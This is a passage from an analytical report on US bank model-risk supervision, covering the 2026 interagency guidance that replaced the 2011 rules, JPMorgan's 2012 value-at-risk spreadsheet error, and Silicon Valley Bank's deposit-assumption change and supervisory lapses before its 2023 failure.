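| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Revenue and losses; checking that loss estimates were appropriate across business lines |
| Santander Holdings USA | 7.9% | Assumptions and analysis behind the plan, among widespread faults |

The ratios come from the Federal Reserve's models, and RBS Citizens had the fifth highest of the 30 banks. So the Federal Reserve objected to the capital plans of banks that had enough capital by its own models, because it did not trust how they had calculated their capital needs. No single weakness at Citigroup would have justified an objection, but supervisors had raised some of the weaknesses before and the bank had not improved enough.

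The four banks could keep paying out at their current rate but could not pay more. They had until June 26, 2014 to submit new plans. Rebuilding the forecasts evidently took more than three months, and at the banks' request the Federal Reserve (2014) extended the deadline to January 5, 2015, when the next annual plans were also due.

This is a much stronger incentive than an ordinary finding, and it applied only to models that forecast revenue and losses in a recession. Banks very likely moved skilled staff toward those models, but the published decisions don't address whether other models suffered. The cited weaknesses were serious, such as being unable to estimate losses in large parts of a bank's business. Three of the four banks were new to the exercise, so inexperience may explain some of the faults.

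Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says the 2011 guidance led to "substantial compliance investment" by banks, particularly in regular validation, documentation standards and the organization of model-risk teams. Orrick, which advises banks on these rules, gives no figures for staff or money.

### Annual validation as a test case

On October 6, 2025, the OCC announced that its guidance did not require community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets, by its definition) to validate their models every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) explains that the announcement was needed because some readers had taken the guidance's "fixed interval" to mean a year and thought each validation had to be a full one. As a result, even small and simple banks had carried out full annual validations. Some had set up their own modeling teams in case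 a supplier's model became unavailable, whether or not their risks justified it.

The misreading could waste considerable staff time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small bank has six models, and that a full validation takes 15 working days and a short review takes two. Fully validating every model every year takes 90 days. Fully validating each model every third year, with a short review in the other two, averages 38 days a year. The 2011 text allowed the second schedule. It saves 52 days a year, about a fifth of one employee's working year, which the bank could spend on live monitoring or not pay for.

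Examinations are a plausible reason for the habit of annual validation that the OCC described. A bank that validates every year always has a report no more than about a year old when examiners arrive. But examiners visit many small banks in good condition only every 18 months, and if those banks were timing validations to the visits, many should have settled on that interval instead.

The wording of the guidance may explain more. In the 2011 text, the sentence on reviewing each model "at least annually" comes three sentences before the one on full validation, in the same paragraph, so a cautious compliance officer could easily read the two as a single requirement.

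Banks' own policies would then have made the habit hard to break. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should write the frequency of validation into its policy, and its internal auditors should test whether validations are on time. If the policy requires validation every year, a validation after 14 months breaches it, and auditors or examiners can report the breach without judging whether the model needed checking.

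The habit of validating models every year may also have other causes. The 2025 announcement also applied to the OCC's separate guidance on interest-rate risk, so some of the habit may have started there. Companies do many things once a year, including budgets and audits, and yearly validation is sensible for some models.

Examiners probably contributed too. The OCC promised to repeat its message to its community-bank examination teams, which would have been less necessary if only the banks had misread the guidance. It also promised not to criticize a bank solely for how often it validated its models, as long as the frequency was reasonable. But the agency did not count the banks involved or the findings that led to their behavior. It described the announcement as the first step in a broader review of its model-risk guidance, and examples of needless work helped justify that review.

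Taken together, this is decent evidence that supervision led some banks to work to a fixed schedule that the guidance did not require, but much weaker evidence that they timed their work to the next examination. The habit seems more likely to have come from a phrase in the guidance, which banks copied into their policies and which examiners and auditors could then check them against.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group for larger banks, mostly those with more than $10 billion in assets, made a related complaint. It told the White House that examiners may object to a bank's model policies even when no model has produced a harmful result or is likely to, and it asked that examiners concentrate on actual outcomes. Yet it considered the 2011 guidance the right foundation for managing models and wanted the same principles to apply to financial companies that are not banks,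 which would also burden its members' competitors.

Outcomes are a poor guide to a model's risk when failures are rare. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that people who use a model may think it safe because their decisions have turned out well so far. A car-loan score built during good years can look excellent until unemployment rises. Examiners who wait for a bad result may learn of the problem at the same time as shareholders. The association's argument is stronger for small, low-risk models.

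### The replacement of April 17, 2026

The three agencies jointly issued the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. It is much shorter than the old one. The OCC also withdrew the 2021 examiners' booklet and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to its accompanying notice, *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13).

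| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | A *complex* method of that kind; simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software don't count |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least annually | No set interval |
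| Full validation | At "some fixed interval", as good practice | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Review of model policies | Annually | No set interval |
| Model inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | "Common industry practice" |

The agencies also stated that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds the stale check on the car-loan score must therefore show that the practice is unsafe or unlawful, not just that the bank departed from the guidance. She may still be able to do so if car loans are a large part of the business. The invented bank, with $4 billion in assets, is also outside the main audience for the guidance, unless it has unusually many or complex models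 or its activities go beyond ordinary community banking.

Many of the old principles survive, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but the tone is different. The 2011 text repeatedly uses the phrase "banks should", while the new one mostly describes "sound practice". On independence, the agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the validators sit in the organization. This avoids rewarding a bank just for its organization chart, but rigor is harder for examiners to judge than reporting lines.

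The new treatment of minor models may change how staff spend their time more than any other revision. A bank can now judge a model immaterial based on its purpose and how much depends on it. The bank then need only identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. It does not have to produce a validation file, the kind of paperwork that banks had complained about.

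Supervisors' priorities still affect how much attention a model gets, however. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that models built to meet regulatory requirements or to manage financial risks generally carry more risk than others. A bank following this advice may give a regulatory model more attention than a commercial model with as much money at stake. There can be good reasons for that, since many regulatory models measure whether the bank is safe.

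The narrower definition excludes only simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, so a statistical model that runs in a spreadsheet still counts. Bank staff have to decide which spreadsheets qualify as models, and examiners are less likely to notice a tool that has been dropped from the inventory. This is a drawback because the agencies in 2011 described spreadsheets and other tools that users build for themselves as "particularly prone to model risk", and spreadsheets played a part in the failure of JPMorgan's value-at-risk model in 2012. Orrick advises banks to reconsider what belongs on their inventories and to revisit policies that contain fixed validation cycles.

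If banks validated models mainly to satisfy examiners, they should now validate less often and keep smaller inventories, with the largest changes for minor models. If they found the work useful, little should change. Either way, less paperwork won't necessarily mean better risk management, because a bank may also cut the total hours. In the earlier example, the bank that paid for 120 hours put only 24 of them into monitoring but prevented about $147,000 of losses. If the pressure from examiners disappears and the board pays for 80 hours, which the team splits evenly, monitoring rises to 40 hours but the losses prevented fall to about $126,000.

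### Leaving out generative AI and AI agents

Another footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered. The guidance therefore applies to a machine-learning version of the car-loan score but not to a generative tool that summarizes an applicant's file for the loan officer, even though both may influence the same decision. The agencies expect banks to use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need.

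In 2021, by contrast, the OCC wrote in the booklet that some AI might meet the definition of a model and that controls should match the risk of the work the AI supports, whether or not it meets that definition. Examiners were to consider whether staff could explain how a complex model reached its results, and whether the bank's policies covered AI models that update themselves as new data arrive. These procedures ended when the booklet was withdrawn.

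The exclusion may have removed less than it seems to, because the reach of the old guidance was already uncertain. Under that guidance, a model had to produce quantitative estimates, and the Consumer Bankers Association had pointed out that text or images might not qualify. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the exclusion and blamed the earlier guidance for regulatory uncertainty that had hurt banks' ability to innovate. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* was less positive, arguing that bankers would have to work out many of the problems for themselves, especially those involving AI agents.

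When the agencies issued the guidance, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future". It would invite comments on model risk in general and on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. A request for information doesn't set expectations for banks. Examiners have other grounds for asking about generative AI and agents, but the model-risk guidance no longer gives a bank a reason to include them in its model inventory.

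## JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, 2012

Nine months after regulators issued the 2011 guidance, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, replaced the model that measured the risk of one of its trading portfolios. The bank's validators reviewed the new model, documented some of its faults and approved it anyway. The reported risk fell by half, the traders kept adding to their positions, and the bank lost about $6.2 billion. OCC examiners worked full time at the bank throughout this period.

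A task force of the bank's own managers published a long report on the episode in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another in March, using internal emails and interviews with examiners. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, doubted the task force's independence, noting that its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched Dimon's own earlier conclusions about himself. That is a good reason to be wary of what the task force wrote about senior managers. It matters less for the findings on the model, because there the task force criticized the bank severely.

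### What value at risk measures

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, usually a day, at a chosen level of confidence. One common method applies past market movements to today's portfolio. Suppose a trading desk calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. The six worst results are losses of $31 million, $19 million, $12 million, $10 million, $9 million and $8 million. The desk would have lost more than $8 million on five of the 100 days, so its one-day VaR at 95 percent confidence is $8 million.

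VaR does not measure how large the losses on the five worst days could be. If the worst loss had been $310 million instead of $31 million, the VaR would still be $8 million.

VaR also depends on the size of the market movements used to calculate it. If a faulty calculation recorded every past movement at half its true size, the calculated losses would halve and the VaR would halve to $4 million. A desk with a VaR limit of $8 million could then double its positions without breaching the limit.

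### From the limit breach to the losses

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. According to the Senate report, the portfolio's net size grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

In mid-January 2012, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and helped push the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. Staff expected to need the increase only briefly, because a new model was nearly ready and they estimated it would cut the CIO's VaR by 44 percent.

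The bank approved the model at the end of January, and the CIO's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), the bank kept the limits it had set under the old model, so the CIO could keep increasing its risk without continuing to exceed them. By the end of March the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion. It lost about $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March.

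On April 13 the bank told investors that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. By May 10 it had gone back to the old model, and that day it restated the average as $129 million and disclosed trading losses of about $2 billion. The losses reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

### What the validators checked

The bank wanted a new model even before the limit breach, because international capital rules were changing and CIO staff thought the old model overstated the portfolio's risk. A quantitative specialist in London began work on a replacement in 2011. He had never built a VaR model, and the task force found that he had asked for more support than he received.

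The Model Review Group, the bank's central validation team, then reviewed the model. It focused on the mathematical method and on test results that the CIO supplied. It required only limited back-testing, which for a VaR model means counting how often actual losses exceeded the estimate. The task force judged that the group did not analyze the results well enough.

They also didn't compare the two models on the same portfolio, which would have been easy because the old model was still running. They decided this was unnecessary, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate. A comparison wouldn't have shown which model was right, but someone would have had to explain why the new one estimated half as much risk.

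During the review, the validators learned that CIO staff had to run the model by hand through a series of Excel spreadsheets, "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another", according to the task force's account quoted in Business Insider. The validators called this process error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate it. They had no basis for thinking the CIO could do so in the time allowed, and neither they nor the CIO's risk managers checked whether it had.

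The validators were also under pressure. On January 23, while the limit breach was still unresolved, the trader the modeler reported to emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the validators sped up their review as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws. In the terms of the 2011 guidance, the group was competent and formally independent of the traders, but it lacked the influence to delay approval until the spreadsheets were fixed.

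Controls were no stronger once the model was in use. The employee who ran the calculations reported to the man who had built the model, which made it awkward to report a fault. Staff often changed the formulas and code. The bank later learned that the Chief Investment Office was running part of the calculation on different software from the package the validators had approved.

### The formula that divided by a sum

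After the losses, the Model Review Group rechecked the spreadsheets and found an error in how they measured changes in hazard rates, which are market-based estimates of how likely a company is to default. The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the task force's explanation that the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one, then "divided by their sum instead of their average, as the modeler had intended".

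Suppose a hazard rate rises from 2.0 percent to 2.2 percent. The difference is 0.2.

- Divided by the average of the two rates, 2.1, the relative change is about 9.5 percent.
- Divided by their sum, 4.2, it is about 4.8 percent.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the faulty formula gives half the correct answer for any pair of rates. Volatility measures how widely changes in rates vary, so halving every change also halves the measured volatility.

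The task force thought the error had probably lowered the CIO's VaR, but it could not establish by how much, when the error entered the spreadsheets or whether it affected every instrument. It is therefore unclear how much of the halving of the VaR was due to the error. Campbell (2016) goes further in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, an article for actuaries, writing that the error led to a significant understatement of the trading risk.

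These details matter because the portfolio contained bets in both directions. Suppose one position would lose $100 million on a bad day and another would gain $80 million, for a net loss of $20 million. If the error halves both figures, the net loss appears to be $10 million. If it halves only the gain, the net loss appears to be $60 million, and the faulty spreadsheet overstates the risk. The two models also had different designs, which probably caused some of the fall in VaR. It may be partly a coincidence that one formula was off by a factor of two and the final figure also changed by a factor of two.

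### What the OCC had on file

The OCC supervised JPMorgan far more closely than a bank on the 18-month examination cycle. Thomas Curry, the head of the OCC, told the Senate in June 2012 that the agency had about 65 examiners on site. In December 2010, the OCC had issued a "matter requiring attention" that required the bank's Chief Investment Office to document its investment decisions and risk controls better. According to the Senate report, Ina Drew, who ran the office, spent 45 minutes on the telephone with an examiner, objecting that senior management already knew what was going on and that there was little need for more limits, controls or reports. The OCC did not make sure that the bank dealt with the finding before the losses began.

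In early 2012 the OCC received bank reports that showed the CIO exceeding its risk limits, in some cases for weeks. It also learned that a new VaR model had sharply reduced the reported risk. Examiners did not follow up on either.

The bank's standard reports to the OCC did not show the performance of the credit derivatives portfolio separately. At a regular meeting in January, CIO managers told examiners that they planned to shrink the portfolio. Some monthly reports on the CIO stopped arriving early in the year, and the OCC didn't ask for them until April, after newspapers reported the size of the trades. When the stories appeared, the OCC at first accepted the bank's assurances that there was little to worry about.

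Several things probably contributed to this inaction. The CIO's main job was to invest spare deposits in fairly safe securities, so examiners had less reason to watch it than the bank's main trading business. A bank's managers are also primarily responsible for resolving breaches of its internal limits. And the new model ended the VaR breach, so an examiner who had meant to ask about it would no longer have seen it in the next report.

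The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank's parent company, also missed opportunities. Its inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014) found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had planned two examinations of the CIO, in 2008 and 2010, and that a Federal Reserve team conducting a horizontal review had recommended another in 2009. None of them took place, and the New York staff did not discuss the risks behind these plans with the OCC.

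The case therefore only partly supports the prediction that banks neglect risks that leave no record. The most useful record was the approval file, which contained the validators' warning about manual spreadsheets and the plan to automate them. Examiners had a legal right to see it. An examiner who read it in February and asked whether the CIO had automated the spreadsheets would have learned that it had not, before most of the losses occurred. She probably would not have found the faulty formula, because that required checking the spreadsheets themselves, and she could not have learned from the file that the modeler's boss had been urging him to press the validators.

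The timing also doesn't fit the prediction that work on models peaks before an examination. The validators hurried because the bank had breached a risk limit and a temporary increase in that limit was about to expire. No published account mentions an approaching examination. Supervisors did influence the project through the new capital rules, which gave the bank a reason to rebuild the model.

### The deficiencies the OCC cited afterward

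The OCC then examined the CIO closely. By the Senate's count, it issued six supervisory letters containing 20 MRAs. In January 2013 it imposed the consent order, which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The order lists deficiencies in trading oversight, risk management, valuation of the positions, internal audit and model risk management. On the same day the Federal Reserve Board (2013) issued an order against the parent company. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* quotes the Board's findings, which included weak oversight of how the bank validated the CIO's models.

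On models, the OCC gave the bank 90 days to submit a plan, which had to ensure compliance with the 2011 guidance. For this bank, voluntary guidance thus became part of an enforceable order. Several of the requirements correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

| What went wrong in 2012 | What the OCC required |
|---|---|
| Validators relied on the CIO's own test results | Prevent "undue reliance on the model developer's input" |
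| Validators gave way under pressure | Give them explicit authority to challenge developers |
| Staff ran the model by hand in spreadsheets | Put safeguards in place before use wherever a model needs manual steps, including spreadsheets that feed it data |
| Nobody checked that the CIO had automated the process | Have a model control officer sign off on the controls, and document reviews after the model goes into use |
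| The CIO used software the validators had not approved | Prevent use that differs materially from the approval, unless a senior manager authorizes it in writing |

Most of these remedies created new records. The bank also had to keep an inventory of its VaR models with details of their data feeds, list every model it used without approval, and search at least once a year for models that broke the rules. A committee of directors had to meet monthly to oversee compliance with the order, and keep minutes.

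Some of this was very likely worthwhile. A signed statement that the spreadsheet controls work gives one named person a reason to check them, and it lets examiners see a part of the job that they could not see before. Explicit authority for validators is harder to verify. The Model Review Group already had the power to refuse approval, and examiners would not be able to tell from a more firmly worded policy whether anyone dared to use it.

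The 2026 guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but it would still cover a VaR model run in Excel, including the faulty division inside it. It is less clear whether the guidance covers small, separate spreadsheets that prepare data for a model. The OCC's order explicitly covered these at JPMorgan, but another bank could now leave them off its inventory unless its validators consider a model's inputs part of their job.

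### Was the model a secondary cause?

Some people who studied the losses thought the model mattered little. Within days of the first disclosure, *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported that experts were divided over whether VaR had been an "innocent bystander" or a "willing accomplice". JPMorgan Chase's early summary, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), emphasized the role of people, saying that the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation of problems were poor and that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio.

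The bank's other risk measures strongly support this view, since several gave clear warnings but none led managers to stop the trading in time. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012.

| Risk measure | Reading in early 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | Above the CIO's $95 million limit in January | The bank temporarily raised its overall limit, then changed the model |
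| Sensitivity to a very small change in credit prices | Above its limit from January, and by more than 1,000 percent in April | Managers let the breach continue |
| Comprehensive risk measure, an estimate of a very bad year's losses | $6.3 billion in February | A senior CIO risk manager called the figure "garbage" |

The last figure was within about $100 million of the eventual loss. This was partly luck, because the measure estimates an extreme loss over a full year and is not a forecast. Still, the bank had a figure of roughly the right size before most of the losses occurred, and a manager dismissed it.

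The bank also had failures of candor that even a perfect VaR model would not have prevented. In July 2012 it cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million, after its investigation cast doubt on whether the traders had valued their positions in good faith. CIO managers had also told the OCC that the portfolio would shrink, but it tripled that quarter.

But the model was particularly important because a VaR breach went to Dimon, the chief executive, for approval, while CIO managers could tolerate breaches of the other measures for months. Under the old model, Dimon would very likely have received another request by early February, and more after that, as the CIO's positions grew. He might have approved them all, as he approved the first, but he would at least have had to decide several times, in writing, to let the risk grow.

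The limit itself was an even simpler safeguard. The old model put the CIO's VaR at $132 million, 39 percent over its $95 million limit. If the bank had halved the limit when the new model halved the VaR figure, the CIO would still have been 39 percent over, at $66 million against $47.5 million. Neither the spreadsheet error nor the missing back-tests would have affected that breach. An examiner could have spotted the mismatch using only the VaR reports from before and after the change, which showed the risk figure falling by half while the limit stayed the same.

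## Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model, 2021–2023

JPMorgan's reported risk fell in 2012 because the bank replaced a model. In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, lowered its own reported risk by changing one assumption about how long customers would leave money in their accounts. It had discussed the change with examiners that January. SVB failed on March 10, 2023, after a run. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

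The case is unusually well documented because the Federal Reserve published examination records that it normally keeps confidential. It also assigned the review of the failure to staff who had not supervised SVB. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to that review cautions that the staff had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight.

### Why the life of a deposit matters

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. It forecast net interest income, the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, usually over the next year. It also calculated the economic value of equity, the present value of the payments a bank expects to receive minus the present value of those it expects to make. Staff recalculate this figure as if interest rates had suddenly risen by, say, one percentage point, and compare the drop with a limit.

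When interest rates rise, a fixed-rate bond loses value because new bonds pay more. But a deposit that earns the customer little or no interest becomes more valuable to the bank, because borrowing the same money elsewhere would now cost more. The bank keeps this gain only as long as the customer leaves the money there. A checking account has no end date, so the bank has to assume how long the deposit will stay.

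As a rule of thumb, a one-percentage-point rise in rates lowers the present value of a future payment by about 1 percent for each year until it is due. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of bonds due in four years, funded by $90 million of deposits and $10 million of equity. Its limit is a 15 percent loss of economic value.

| Assumed deposit life | Fall in value of bonds | Fall in value of deposits owed | Loss of economic value | 15% limit |
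|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $4.0 million | $1.8 million | $2.2 million (22%) | Breached |
| 3 years | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | $1.3 million (13%) | Met |
| 6 months | $4.0 million | $0.45 million | $3.55 million (35.5%) | Breached |

The bank ends the breach by assuming that deposits stay for three years instead of two, without selling a bond or gaining a depositor. A longer deposit life would also raise the starting value and make the percentage loss even smaller, but the example doesn't include this effect. If customers actually leave after six months, the bank loses more than a third of its equity when interest rates rise by one point, regardless of the deposit life used in the model.

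SVB had little reason to assume that its deposits would last long. By the end of 2022, more than 94 percent of them were above the insurance limit, and its start-up customers steadily spent their cash between funding rounds. SVB based its change to a longer assumed deposit life on a consultant's study and its own analysis. But the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the April 2023 review, describes the change as poorly supported, partly because many of the deposits were recent and the bank had little history to go on. Rising rates also tend to shorten the life of deposits, because customers move their money to accounts that pay more.

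The change brought SVB back within its limit, but rates kept rising and the economic-value measure exceeded the limit again later in 2022. It had done so on and off since 2017.

SVB's managers cared more about the income forecast, which gave false reassurance by predicting that higher rates would raise earnings. They ignored the correct warning from the economic-value measure. Between March and July 2022, they removed all the hedges that protected the bank against rising rates. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept included the income measure but not the economic-value measure. The board's risk committee heard about the economic-value breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did.

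### From $100 billion to failure

The Federal Reserve assigns banks to supervisory teams by size. SVB's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, so it would move from the regional-bank program to the large-bank program. The review dates the transfer to February 2021, and the inspector general dates it to June, when the bank's average assets over four quarters reached the threshold. The regional-bank team finished its annual ratings before the large-bank team took over that summer.

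| Date | Silicon Valley Bank | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | | The regional team rates the bank 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| August–November 2021 | | The new team examines liquidity, issues six findings and postpones its ratings |
| January 2022 | Discusses assuming a longer deposit life | |
| March–April 2022 | Starts removing hedges, adopts the new assumption and presents a list of gaps in its interest-rate risk management | Record no concerns and leave their plan for the year unchanged |
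| May 2022 | | Issue three MRIAs, on the board, the risk-management program and internal audit |
| July–August 2022 | Removes its last hedges | Complete a model-risk examination with no findings; downgrade the bank to 3 overall but leave market risk at 2 |
| October–November 2022 | Tells supervisors that income will fall | Issue an MRA on interest-rate modeling and plan to lower the market-risk rating to 3 |
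| March 8–10, 2023 | Announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities, loses $42 billion of deposits in a day and fails | Have not yet issued the downgrade or a planned enforcement agreement |

Testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the 2022 downgrade in June, but the Federal Reserve's letter is dated August 17.

The model-risk examination began on July 18, three months after SVB changed its deposit assumption, but the examiners may have been looking at other models. In November, examiners in a different examination concluded that the bank's interest-rate simulations were unreliable, because income had fallen when the model predicted a rise. Examiners had noted in earlier years that SVB did no back-testing, but they issued a finding only after actual results had contradicted the model.

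The run was far faster than anyone would expect if they assumed deposits would stay for years. On the morning of March 10, customers asked to withdraw another $100 billion. Together with the previous day's withdrawals, that was roughly 85 percent of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion over 16 days.

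### The 31 open findings

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed. The Federal Reserve lists them all, and the list does add up to 31, of which 12 were MRIAs. It leaves out four findings on consumer protection. The total was about triple the number at peer firms, so a typical peer had about ten. Grouped by subject, the findings look like this:

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 |
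| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, risk-management program and internal audit | 3 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Vendors and other third parties | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Trust services | 1 |
| Interest-rate modeling | 1 |

Only seven of the 31 findings directly concerned the two risks that brought the bank down, losses on its securities and deposits that customers could withdraw quickly. Several of the others may have been well justified. The total makes it hard to argue that examiners were idle, though it doesn't show how much work each finding required. Three explanations for the examiners' failure to deal with the interest-rate risk recur in the official reports and the later debate: the examination cycle was too slow for a fast-growing bank, they put governance and process first, or they saw the danger and did not press the bank to act.

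### A cycle too slow for the bank's growth

SVB's assets doubled from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $100 billion in 2020, and doubled again by the end of 2021. The regional team's scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because the Federal Reserve paused on-site work during the pandemic. The Fed judged SVB to be low risk, since technology firms were less exposed to the pandemic than hotels and restaurants, and canceled five targeted examinations.

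Supervisors also had problems with a model of their own, a statistical tool for planning examination hours that was designed for smaller banks. For 2020, it recommended 2,880 hours on SVB's credit risk and 50 on its liquidity. The regional team spent more hours in total than the tool recommended, but one interviewee told the Federal Reserve OIG that the tool's recommendations were "a detrimental handcuff".

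The transfer caused further delay. The new team wasn't fully recruited until August 2022, by which time SVB had grown from about $161 billion to $211 billion. Managers had considered a downgrade in the fall of 2021, but decided they needed more evidence to overturn ratings that were only a few months old. Earlier studies found that ratings lose accuracy within a few quarters. At SVB, the outdated rating also delayed the new one, and the next ratings letter came 15 months after the last.

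The annual ratings calendar then delayed the final downgrade. Examiners agreed in November 2022 that the market-risk rating should fall to 3, but planned to tell the bank in the first quarter of 2023, along with its other ratings.

Still, a shortage of visits can't be the main explanation, because the annual examinations did find the interest-rate risk. The San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank met every requirement on examination frequency, and the inspector general counts more than 40 examinations, inspections and ratings assessments between January 2018 and March 2023. Supervisors spent 24,719 hours on SVB in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2019.

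### Governance before interest rates

In 2022 the new team considered a thorough examination of interest-rate risk. According to the Federal Reserve, the team put governance and liquidity first and postponed the examination to the third quarter of 2023, though one person interviewed by the inspector general remembered the date as May 2023. This was an easy choice because supervisors focus their planning on areas with poor ratings or open findings, and interest-rate risk had been rated satisfactory for years. Since supervisors had not examined it in depth, they had not found enough problems to justify doing so.

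The draft enforcement agreement reflected the same priorities. It covered the board, risk management, information technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit, but not interest-rate risk as a separate subject.

SVB's staff appear to have followed the examiners' lead. The reviewers found that internal materials on risk management focused more on complying with large-bank rules or answering examiners' findings than on the bank's actual risks. SVB's internal auditors had been reporting faulty data and weak controls in the interest-rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get the problems fixed. Examiners issued no finding that supported the auditors until November 2022. This fits the prediction that banks work on the problems examiners cite. But the managers also had a financial reason to ignore the models, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and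 included no measure of risk.

The faults in SVB's interest-rate modeling were themselves faults of process, which counts against the view that process was simply a distraction. The bank did no back-testing and little testing of its assumptions, and it had no written explanation of how it set its limits. An examiner would have been right to issue a finding on these gaps in 2020, even though the finding would have been about paperwork.

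Second, the regional team had the opposite bias and did no better. It gave more weight to financial results than to risk management, and it kept rating management satisfactory despite known weaknesses because SVB was profitable and appeared to have ample liquid assets. The new team paid more attention to risk management just as SVB's finances were getting worse. In its August 2022 letter, the new team treated the bank's large holdings of cash and government-backed securities as partial protection against the risks of rapid growth. By the end of that year, SVB had $15.2 billion of unrecognized losses on securities it planned to hold to maturity, compared with total equity of $15.5 billion.

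Findings on the right subject weren't always enough either. The six liquidity findings of November 2021 led SVB to build a better test of whether it could survive a run. By the end of August 2022, the new test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October SVB again improved a reported figure by changing a model. It revised some of the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to evaluate it in a horizontal review in 2023.

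### Warnings that never became findings

Examiners could see SVB's breaches of its economic-value limit in the annual examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2020 one examiner proposed a written advisory about the bank's failure to report and correct them. In 2021 the bank's lack of testing of key assumptions led to a proposed supervisory observation. Neither required SVB to do anything. The reviewers concluded that these weaknesses should have led to a matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA).

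In these examinations, a single examiner handled interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and model risk too, in two or three weeks. At that pace, an examiner could easily notice a breach without working out what it implied.

Other Federal Reserve staff sent warnings. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal report noted the breach of the economic-value limit in the last quarter of 2021. A special report in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrecognized losses relative to capital. The team supervising the bank did not shift its attention in response. In February 2023, staff used SVB as an example in a presentation to the Board of Governors, less than a month before the bank failed.

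The warnings led to little action. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that no formal policy required this and that its effect on SVB is hard to judge. In 2021, though, staff told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement on information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) gives another reason, which is that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a minor concern to an enforcement action were often unclear, and this may have caused delay. A later GAO report (2024) adds that the agency had no enforceable standards on governance and risk management.

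The evidence for a failure to escalate is strongest for 2020 and 2021, when examiners recorded the breaches but left them as minor remarks. They misjudged what the breaches meant, and didn't regard interest rates as a material danger to SVB until late 2022. For 2022, the decision to put governance and liquidity first explains more, since it postponed the one examination that would probably have shown how serious the problem was. The slow examination cycle made both errors more damaging.

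An earlier finding might not have saved the bank. By March 2023 SVB still hadn't finished arranging the emergency funding that examiners had asked about in November 2021. But an MRIA in early 2022 would have reached the board while the hedges were still in place. It would also have made it harder for managers to end a limit breach by assuming that deposits would stay longer.

### How each side uses the case

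Critics of supervision point to the 31 findings. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that examiners had relied on matters requiring attention (MRAs) that were neither prioritized nor directed at the financial risks that caused the failure. The witness also argued that ratings were so subjective that they often bore no relation to SVB's risk. On this view, examiners should issue fewer findings and aim them at threats to a bank's finances.

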